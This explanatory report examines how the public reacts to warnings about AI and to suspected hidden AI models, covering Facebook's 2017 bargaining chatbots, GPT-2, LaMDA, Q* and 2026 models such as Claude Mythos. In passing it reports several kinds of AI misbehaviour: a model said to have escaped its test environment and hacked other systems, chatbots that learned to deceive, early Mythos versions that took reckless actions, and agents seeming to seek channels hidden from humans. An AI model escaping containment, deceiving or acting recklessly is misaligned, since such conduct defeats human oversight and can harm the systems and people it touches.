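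The Harvard audience was very unrepresentative. Its members had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title, and their average estimate beforehand was three times the average among AI researchers in a 2023 survey (16.2%). The study had no control group. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and those who found Soares unconvincing may have been more likely to leave without filling it in. Soares co-authored the study and has spent years arguing for the view that the audience moved towards.

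A randomized experiment on the tone of warnings avoids the worst of these problems. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. All three articles said that AI might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but the hopeful one focused on what people were doing to prevent it. The frightening article raised estimates of existential risk the most. Of the people who read it, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing.

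Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect. Making a warning more alarming may therefore frighten readers more but make them somewhat less likely to believe it. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. Johanna used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences. The dissertation also tested many outcomes without firm predictions.

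### Why some people reject the warning

Most people in these studies did not change their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives some idea of what they may have been thinking. Rethink Priorities had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new group to explain their answers in their own words and sorted the replies of the 342 who disagreed.

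| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Fewer than a quarter of these people flatly denied that AI would cause extinction. Many objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and some may have thought AI was dangerous, but less so than nuclear war. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% compared with 28%), and climate change came up often.

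Some respondents also judged unseen AI by the products they knew, and found this reassuring. One person wrote that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take down text messages reliably, so a dangerous AI felt a long way off. That argument was stronger in 2023 than it would be now. Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise since, so it isn't clear whether these people have changed their minds or found another objection. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the reasons people give for an opinion are not always what produced it. Someone who simply dislikes alarming talk may cite climate change because it sounds like a respectable reason.

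An actual incident might persuade people who think that AI is not dangerous yet. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that registered their reactions while listening to a script about AI risk. In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed future catastrophe as scaremongering.

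Engagious also changed other parts of the script between July and August, such as replacing an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, and it did not assign people to the two scripts at random. We therefore can't attribute the whole difference in results to the incident. But unlike an executive's warning, a story about something that has happened does answer the objection that nothing has happened yet.

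### From belief to action

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI risk would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025, the researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in sets of four. Each person saw 15 sets and picked the most and least compelling message in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

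The researchers suggest that extinction messages ranked last because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Any of these explanations could be true, but the test did not examine why people preferred one message to another. The ranking also can't show how any of the six themes compares with no message at all, so last place does not mean that extinction messages have no effect. The researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on how to, and they argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. But they take existential risk seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to rank last.

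People who choose a message in a survey also may not go on to write to a politician. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about losing their jobs to AI but seldom connected this with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Johanna found that readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about the risks. The effects were small, and people often don't do what they tell a survey they will do.

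These findings are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. For example, a woman who reads that AI could end humanity may raise her estimate of the danger from 5% to 10% and still sign a petition about chatbots and children first, because she has children, knows what the petition would change, and can't see what her signature would do about extinction. People may also support action without accepting the warning. In the first round of Engagious' focus groups, participants backed all six proposed policies, such as mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

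### What news of an AI advance does to trust

Most people hear about AI through news of what it can do, and news of an impressive advance may affect their trust even if it carries no warning. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) come closest to testing this in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*. In March and April 2024, they randomly divided 1,491 members of an American probability panel into two groups. One group read three short passages from news and science websites about AI advances in language, medicine and dating. The other read about non-AI research in the same fields. After each passage, people rated their trust in the advance from 1 to 5.

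People trusted the AI advance less in every field. The table gives each gap in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, a gap of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large. The last column shows how much of each gap was associated with differences in how afraid readers felt.

| Field | AI passage | Other passage | Gap in trust | Part linked to fear |
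|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 translating and writing | How babies learn language from rhythm | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Medicine | A program that detects cervical cancer in images | An experimental treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Dating | Chatbots as romantic companions | The brain chemistry of love | 1.22 | 0.13 |

Fear accounted for about a sixth of the gap in language and a tenth in dating. In medicine, its share was too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly half of the gap in medicine was associated with readers being less excited by the AI program than by the new treatment. In dating, the largest part was associated with readers seeing less benefit to humanity in the AI program. Nikolova and Angrisani did not assign people to feel afraid, so readers' distrust of GPT-4 may have caused their fear rather than the other way around.

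Women reacted to AI more warily than men. In medicine, the gap was 0.35 among women and close to zero among men. In language, the gap was about 1.04 among people over 60 and 0.58 among everyone else.

The main weakness is that the paired passages differ in much more than whether they involve AI. The passages about love pair a chatbot that acts as a girlfriend, a product that might exploit lonely people, with a study of how the hormone oxytocin works in the brain. "Trust" may also have different meanings, since trusting a finding about babies means believing it is true, while trusting GPT-4 means being willing to rely on what it writes. The gap was smallest for the cancer passages, which are the most alike because both describe a medical tool that might save lives. Much of the distrust in the other two fields may therefore have been a reaction to the particular product.

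The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show that news of AI advances lowers trust. Readers may have trusted GPT-4 even less before they learned what it could do. The experiment does show that people don't trust an impressive AI result as readily as they trust other research. The language passage is the most relevant to the suspicion of hidden AI, because it described the models behind ChatGPT, and fear mattered most for that passage. But the question was about trust in the advance, so a reader who was afraid of GPT-4 might still have thought OpenAI was completely honest about it.

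### Whether it matters who gives the warning

People rate AI scientists as less prudent than other scientists, and they trust independent experts more than AI companies, so a warning's effect might depend on who gives it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the speaker, though on another subject, in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They showed 2,142 Americans a short text, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist, saying that AI was good or bad for the environment. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

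The bad news lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The good news raised them by 20 and 21 points, respectively. The speaker made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes the researchers measured, which was whether people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it.

The source of an extinction warning may still matter. The journalist in this experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on the same authority. Unlike an AI executive, neither speaker had a product to sell or inside knowledge.

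Alarm about one effect of AI may spread to others. In the experiment, people who read that AI was bad for the environment also became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity in general, by about 10 points, while those who read the good news did not become more optimistic. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the bad news was about AI as a whole and the good news was mostly about saving energy in buildings, which could explain the difference.

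Other evidence on whether the speaker matters is weaker still. Engagious found that the names of three executives persuaded liberals more than conservatives, but no comparison group heard the same argument from somebody else. In Georgiadis's surveys, a CNN video featuring Stephen Hawking seemed especially effective. One reader of the results credited Hawking's reputation, and another credited James Barrat, a fluent speaker who also appeared in the video. Either explanation could be right, because the evidence comes from a single video and the surveys did not test a version without Hawking.

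No published experiment appears to have given people the same warning about AI's dangers from a company, an academic and a former employee, or to have asked them afterwards how much they trusted the speaker. This is a serious gap because people can believe a warning but lose respect for the speaker, or admire the speaker's honesty but dismiss the prediction. Researchers who asked only about the danger would count the first response as a success and the second as a failure.

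Researchers also don't appear to have tested how people react when they learn that a company has withheld a model. People could infer from such an announcement both that the model is powerful and that the company was careful, so it could increase fear and trust together. To separate the effect of the withholding from that of the model's abilities, an experimenter could describe the same model to everyone, then tell half of them that the company had released it and the other half that it had held it back. The experimenter would also have to ask participants whether they think the company has other models it hasn't mentioned, because people who hear a company admit to one secret may decide that it is being open, or may start to wonder whether it has others.

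## Four earlier episodes of suspected hidden AI, 2017 to 2023

In four episodes between 2017 and 2023, many people came to believe that a company had built a more alarming AI system than it admitted. These episodes give some idea of how people react to such suspicions, and enough information has since come out to compare most of what they suspected with what happened.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

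On 14 June 2017, Facebook announced that its researchers had trained chatbots to bargain. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which two chatbots had to divide a few books, hats and balls. The items had different values for each chatbot, and neither could see the other's values. Both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then had it negotiate with another model and rewarded it for getting good deals.

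When both models learned from this practice, they drifted from ordinary English, because the reward depended on the deal and not on grammar. A chatbot might repeat a word to show how many items it wanted. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates "i i can i i i everything else" as a proposal to take three items and leave the rest. The researchers prevented the drift by letting only one model learn and regularly retraining it on the human negotiations.

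Facebook publicly released the code with its announcement, which also disclosed that the chatbots had developed their own language for negotiating. People later suspected that the engineers had lost control of the chatbots, or feared they would, and had switched them off.

BOOM, an Indian fact-checking website, traced how the story spread. On 14 July, Fast Co. Design published an article asking whether researchers should stop AI from inventing languages, with a sample of the chatbots' odd conversation. The next day, Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called such talk irresponsible, and the two men quarrelled in public. At the end of July, several websites combined the chatbots' conversation with references to the *Terminator* films. Most Indian news outlets took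 the story from a news agency. The agency had taken it from Tech Times, which had linked to a website called Inquisitr. The agency also wrongly reported that the experiment came after the quarrel.

Gizmodo collected headlines such as "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian broadcaster called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Independent also put the shutdown in its headline and explained only in the article that the researchers had not panicked.

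Mike Lewis, who led the research, told the fact-checking website Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted chatbots that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which the bots used English strangely and began rewarding them for using it properly. A Facebook spokesperson gave the same reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, and stressed that the system was experimental and not a product. The Fast Co. Design writer also told BOOM that, as he understood it, Facebook had reprogrammed the chatbots. The headlines had a small basis in fact, because the researchers did stop some experiments, but they didn't do so out of fear.

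Outside specialists were unimpressed by the private language. Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student who had worked at OpenAI, told The Register that programs often develop simple codes when they have to cooperate. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University said the chatbots were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". He also partly blamed large companies, which he thought promoted their research too aggressively.

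The deception described in the paper was a better reason for concern than the garbled English. The chatbots sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so they could later concede it. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the chatbots had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. But the chatbots were not very good negotiators. The version that bargained hardest reached a deal in only 57% of its negotiations with people, compared with 80% when both negotiators were human.

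The experiment is well documented, but nobody seems to have measured how many people believed the headlines or still do. The story came back in early 2026 with Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post. Some agents seemed to be asking for private channels that humans couldn't read. Kahn reports that a researcher looked into the three most popular screenshots and found that two came from people marketing messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist. Dhruv Batra, who had worked on the Facebook chatbots, pointed out that the models behind such agents had probably learned from news stories about the experiment.

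### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for a page or more, and said it would not release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites concern that people would use it to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI published samples of the model's writing, test results and a much smaller version that anyone could use.

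The public knew from the beginning that a stronger model existed, but people disagreed about why OpenAI had withheld it. Some thought GPT-2 must be extremely dangerous. Many AI researchers suspected that it was just a larger version of something familiar and that OpenAI wanted attention.

OpenAI's announcement made more modest claims than either view suggests. OpenAI said that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text only about half the time, even on popular subjects, and sometimes described fires burning under water. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, admitted that the decision might be wrong, and expected that some other researchers could build the same model. It hoped to give people time to discuss the effects of such models.

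How OpenAI briefed the press made the danger seem more definite. It gave journalists the news early under an embargo, so many alarming stories appeared on the same day. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that a few journalists had tried the full model before OpenAI released its research, and that one resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The Next Web criticised OpenAI for sending an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of publishing AI models in general. Readers could easily conclude that OpenAI knew this model to be dangerous. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had only been unsure that it was safe, and were more worried about text generators in general.

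Researchers were annoyed that reporters had seen the model before they had. François Chollet, who created a popular AI programming library, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that people who worked on AI policy mostly approved because they wanted researchers to think about misuse before publishing, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. Others had mixed views, including Oren Etzioni, whose institute had used a similar release plan for its own model. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but doubted that all the fanfare was justified.

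OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explains that the intervals gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits of each larger version. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text generated by three of the four versions. The table gives sizes in parameters, the values that a model learns during training.

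| Release in 2019 | Size of model | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Readers found the final version barely more convincing than the one before it, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. When it did, OpenAI wrote that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had not found anyone using it for either, and it added that it could not know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

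*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-2's successor, reports that the company monitored online forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation. Its researchers found a lot of talk about misuse after GPT-2's announcement, but fewer experiments and no successful uses. The talk tended to follow media coverage, so warnings about GPT-2 may have given some criminals the idea of trying it, though they evidently had little success. OpenAI also consulted specialists on state-backed hackers, and these specialists had seen no discernible change in those groups' operations.

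It is still unclear whether holding GPT-2 back prevented any harm. Criminals may have had too little time with the model, or they may have misused it without anyone noticing. But most likely GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth their trouble, since the specialists saw no convincing evidence that such models wrote better text than existing methods. Withholding the model could not have kept it from determined people for long. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies.

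OpenAI's view of the episode has changed. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the decision as an example of treating AI systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had helped to plan the release, accused the company of rewriting history. He thought releasing GPT-2 gradually had been reasonable given what OpenAI knew in 2019. Brundage was defending his own work, but he had a point, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small. People had much the same argument in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos.

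### LaMDA, 2022

Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in 2021, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, talked about using the technology in Google's search engine and voice assistant (Michigan Public, 2022). Members of the public could not talk to LaMDA. On 11 June 2022, The Washington Post reported that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, believed it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so most readers had never had a fluent conversation with an AI.

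People who believed Lemoine thought that Google was keeping a conscious being locked up and denying that it was conscious. Lemoine was more cautious in his internal report. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy* quotes his description of LaMDA as "possibly the most intelligent man-made artifact ever created". But he also wrote in the report that nobody could yet settle whether LaMDA was sentient.

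Lemoine had been testing whether LaMDA would produce hate speech. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* describes how he compiled transcripts of nine conversations, in which the chatbot called itself a person, discussed its rights and expressed a fear of being switched off. He took his evidence to two senior people at Google, who rejected it. By the time he went to the press, Google had put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, a step that Fortune (2022) also reported. A company may discipline an employee for breaking confidentiality whether his claims are right or wrong, but the leave probably made the story more convincing to some readers, since a company that silences an employee can look as though it has something to hide.

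The public had only the transcripts that Lemoine had chosen and could not ask LaMDA other questions. This matters for interpreting the passage quoted in DW's *Google's 'sentient' AI*, in which LaMDA wrote that it needed to be accepted "as a real person" during a conversation about a film in which a robot tries to convince people that it is sentient. A program that imitates human conversation would naturally write that in such a context.

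Google replied that a team including ethicists had reviewed Lemoine's claims and found no evidence for them and a lot against them. Its spokesperson also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and no one else had made such sweeping claims, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022). This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most of those people were probably not looking for sentience, and those who suspected it had a good reason to keep quiet after seeing what happened to Lemoine.

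Most specialists who commented agreed with Google's conclusion, and their reason didn't depend on trusting the company. LaMDA had learned from a huge amount of human writing, and Google had then trained it to choose the answers human raters would like best. People often write about their rights and their fear of death, so a good imitator would produce similar sentences whether or not it felt anything. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the claim "nonsense on stilts". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that people had not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind a machine's words.

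Google fired Lemoine in July 2022. In March 2023, it opened access to Bard, a chatbot that at first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, so anyone with access could try a close relative of the hidden system. Many users found it less impressive than ChatGPT. This was good evidence that Google had not been hiding an extraordinarily clever program, but little evidence about whether LaMDA was sentient, because a being could have feelings without being clever.

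There is no agreed test for whether an AI system has feelings, so specialists rejected Lemoine's evidence without being able to prove him wrong. Google and Anthropic now openly study whether AI could be conscious, according to Сизов (2026) in *Блейка Лемуан попереджав людство, що ШІ може бути свідомим*, a Ukrainian article based on reporting by The Washington Post. Most brain scientists still doubt that current models are conscious or soon will be, and the newer research doesn't make Lemoine's transcripts any better as evidence.

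### Q*, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The board still did not explain what he had been less than candid about. The day before his dismissal, Altman had told a meeting of world leaders that he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward".

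Many people connected the two events. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had voted to dismiss Altman, and Fortune (2023) described speculation about what had scared him. One theory was that OpenAI had built AGI, or something close to it, and that the board had dismissed Altman out of alarm.

On 22 November, Reuters published a story that seemed to confirm this, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023). Two anonymous sources said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. One source linked the discovery to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do.

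Reuters also changed its account of the letter's importance. An early version of the story, republished by NDTV, called the letter and the discovery "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman". A later version called them a key development "ahead of" his dismissal, which states only the timing. Both versions described the letter as one of many grievances, but the theory that the discovery alone explained the dismissal was simpler and more exciting.

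The story contained several separate claims, and the evidence for some was much better than for others.

| Claim | Evidence in November 2023 | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a project called Q* | Anonymous sources, and an internal email reported by Fortune | Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry |
| Q* could solve school mathematics | One anonymous source | OpenAI released a model that was very good at mathematics, but no results for Q* itself |
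| Researchers sent the board a warning letter | Two anonymous sources, contradicted by another | No copy appears to have become public |
| The letter helped cause Altman's dismissal | The same two sources | Later accounts gave other reasons |

A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* reports this and notes that The Information wrote about the breakthrough but not the letter. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Mira Murati, one of the company's executives, had told employees what the media were about to report, but did not comment on whether the reports were accurate. Altman later called the affair an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that something real had leaked but doesn't show how much of the story was right.

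Later accounts explain the dismissal without a frightening discovery. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati told board members she doubted Altman's leadership, and she, Sutskever and another board member, Helen Toner, began to document his conduct. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of research. WilmerHale was working for OpenAI, but the review's conclusion fits the independent account.

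The mathematical ability Reuters described was not remarkable in itself, because GPT-4, which was already available to the public, solved about nine in ten problems on a standard test of school mathematics. If Q* was important, it was because of its method. OpenAI had been open about its interest in the subject, and in May 2023 it had published research on training a model to check each step of a mathematical solution.

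In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Journalists identified it as a product of the Strawberry project. OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while GPT-4o, its main model at the time, solved 13%. The people who said in November 2023 that OpenAI had made a breakthrough in reasoning therefore seem to have been right, but the resulting model was neither AGI nor a threat to humanity.

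OpenAI has never explained exactly what Q* was. Outsiders guessed from the name that it combined two older methods, Q-learning and A* search, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. It is also unclear how much of the reasoning model came from Q* and how much from work OpenAI did in the ten months afterwards. The letter may have existed, and the people who wrote it may have been worried about where the research would lead, not about what Q* could already do.

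### How the four cases compare

An unreleased system existed in three of the four cases. Facebook's chatbots were not a product, but the company had published its methods and code before anyone became alarmed.

| Episode | What outsiders could examine at the time | What many people feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's chatbots | The paper and the code | Engineers had shut them down in a panic | The researchers changed the experiment to keep the chatbots speaking English |
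| GPT-2 | Samples and a small version | The full model was too dangerous for the public | OpenAI released it and saw no strong evidence of misuse |
| LaMDA | Transcripts chosen by Lemoine | Google was hiding a sentient being | Specialists rejected the evidence, and Google later released a smaller version |
| Q* | Nothing | A discovery that threatened humanity had led to Altman's dismissal | OpenAI had probably made a real advance in reasoning, but later accounts gave other reasons for the dismissal |

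Openness made the rumour about Facebook easy to correct but did not stop it, because most of the people who spread it had read other news stories and not the paper. Batra objected publicly on 31 July, and by 2 August the BBC had investigated and debunked the story, as The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reported. By contrast, outsiders had nothing to examine when the Q* rumour spread, and OpenAI took almost ten months to release a model that helped them judge which parts of it were true.

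In the three cases with an unreleased system, the public could use that system or a close relative within nine or ten months of the first alarm. Google had kept LaMDA to itself for at least a year before that, but it had announced the model publicly. These cases fit the mild suspicion, that companies are somewhat ahead of their products, much better than the idea that they are hiding something far more advanced. But Google and OpenAI had commercial reasons to release these systems, so the episodes don't show how long a company could hide a model it never intended to sell.

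People repeatedly gave frightening explanations for events that had ordinary ones. Researchers often change experiments, and boards dismiss executives they don't trust, but both events seemed to need a special explanation when a mysterious AI was involved. The secrecy heuristic may have contributed in the cases of LaMDA and Q*, because people had few other ways to judge what they couldn't see.

People who dismissed the alarm were sometimes wrong too. GPT-2 was too weak to be much use to criminals, but OpenAI's warning that such models would make it cheaper to produce fake text at scale was correct about later models. Anyone who dismissed Q* in 2023 because it could only do grade-school mathematics would have been right about its abilities at the time but would have badly underestimated what the same line of research would produce within a year.

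## Unreleased models in 2026 and the public response

In the earlier episodes, companies usually had something less alarming than people feared. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had models they considered too risky to offer to everyone without restrictions, and they published some of what those models could do. People now knew that stronger unreleased models existed, but they still had to work out how much stronger the models were and what else the companies might be withholding.

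### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives the model's skill at hacking as the main reason. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because someone who finds such a flaw can either repair it or use it to break in, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it for cybersecurity.

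Anthropic made an early version of the model available to its staff on 24 February, and the public first learned of it through an accidental data leak in March, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The model's existence was therefore secret for at most five weeks after staff began using it. Anthropic may have intended to announce it anyway, but outsiders can't tell how long it would have waited.

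Anthropic disclosed in the announcement that early versions of the model had occasionally taken reckless actions during internal use, and that it had found problems in its own safety processes. It judged the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions to be very low, but higher than for the company's previous models. A company that only wanted to look safe would have left this out, though describing a model as reckless and highly capable also advertises its capability.

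Outsiders could check part of what Anthropic said about hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic counted "thousands" of serious flaws but had not yet reported how many it had validated. Anthropic did describe a few. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash computers over the internet. Another was a chain of flaws that let the model take control of a computer running Linux. Developers have repaired both, so other specialists could examine them. But 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired in April, so Anthropic could not yet prove its claim of thousands without showing criminals where to attack.

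### Whether Anthropic was being careful or advertising

In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic had a much better reason for caution than OpenAI had with GPT-2, because Anthropic had watched Mythos break into software, while OpenAI had not known what its model might do. He thought selling access to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers ways into essentially all the world's software. He also noted that Anthropic could in theory have used those flaws itself, which is a reason to care what a company does with a model even when it doesn't sell access.

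In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the psychologist Gary Marcus described the episode as a publicity routine, which he summarised as "Scare, hype, release." He wrote that Anthropic had alarmed the press and held meetings in Washington, and that its valuation had jumped. Two months later, the company was selling a similar model. Marcus added that some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had since moved to Anthropic.

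Anthropic released that similar model, Fable 5, on 9 June. Nolan notes that this was just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic then had an obvious interest in seeming powerful and responsible, and in having a new product to sell.

The June release is weaker evidence for Marcus's view than it appears, because Anthropic did not give the public the ability that had worried it. Fable 5's safeguards block answers in high-risk areas such as hacking and biology and usually pass the question to an older, weaker model. Only vetted partners got Mythos 5, the version for specialists. Anthropic said that at least 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the older model, so most customers would hardly have noticed the restriction. Safeguards can fail, and the company accepted more risk in June than in April, but releasing a restricted version does not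 show that the original was harmless.

Marcus also pointed out that the world had not ended. But few potential attackers had access to Mythos Preview, so two quiet months are weak evidence of what would have happened if more of them had.

Anthropic stated in a footnote that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so it gave up sales voluntarily. That suggests sincerity, though a critic could reply that Anthropic chose the option that would get the most attention.

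Later evidence mostly supports the claim that Mythos Preview's hacking ability was real. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that researchers had found using the model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither threatened any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details and let cryptographers examine them. Finding such attacks takes a different skill from finding flaws in ordinary software, but a mediocre model would have been very unlikely to manage it.

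Others also took the danger seriously. Intelligence agencies warned in June that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months away rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, though their statement named no company. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported this and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares soon. OpenAI had no reason to help Anthropic's advertising, but it could have been copying that advertising.

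This evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's caution was justified, though Marcus may still be right that the company enjoyed the publicity. It is still unclear how much Mythos added to what attackers could already do. Independent researchers could test this by giving older public models the same software and counting how many of the same flaws those models find.

### How far ahead Anthropic was

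Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February and the public got Fable 5 on 9 June, 105 days or about three and a half months later. The AI evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task AI can do was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. If progress was steady, the size of the lead was:

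lead = 2^(months ahead ÷ months to double) = 2^(3.45 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.9

If the best public model could do tasks that take a person ten hours, Anthropic's staff would have had one that could do tasks that take about nineteen. This is a useful advantage but far from a secret superintelligence.

The estimate treats the February and June models as equally capable, but they were different models. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of "a new large language model". If the new model was more capable than the February one, Anthropic was less than three and a half months ahead of the public when it released Fable 5, unless it already had an even newer model. The version that staff began using in February was also an early one, probably weaker than the finished Mythos Preview.

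METR's rate also adds uncertainty, because it dates from late 2026 and comes mainly from software tasks. With a doubling time of seven months, the lead would be only about 1.4. But Anthropic found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend, so assuming steady progress could understate the lead. In hacking and biology, the gap did not close in June, because ordinary customers couldn't use the new model's abilities in those areas.

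OpenAI kept GPT-4 unreleased for about seven months. METR estimated that, in the years up to early 2025, the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months, so by that measure OpenAI was ahead of the public by a factor of about two. When AI improves faster, a company can have the same lead with a much shorter delay.

### Mathematics as evidence of a hidden model

In autumn 2026, the public got unusually good evidence of what unreleased models could do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about a mathematical function closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model also helped produce hundreds of proofs, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills,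 2026).

Anyone with the right training can check a proof without using the model that found it. Mathematicians can also write a proof in a formal language so that a computer verifies every step, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the famous problem. Outsiders had no such proof to examine when rumours spread about OpenAI's Q* in 2023, but in 2026 they could know that Anthropic's model had produced something extraordinary without trusting the company or an anonymous source.

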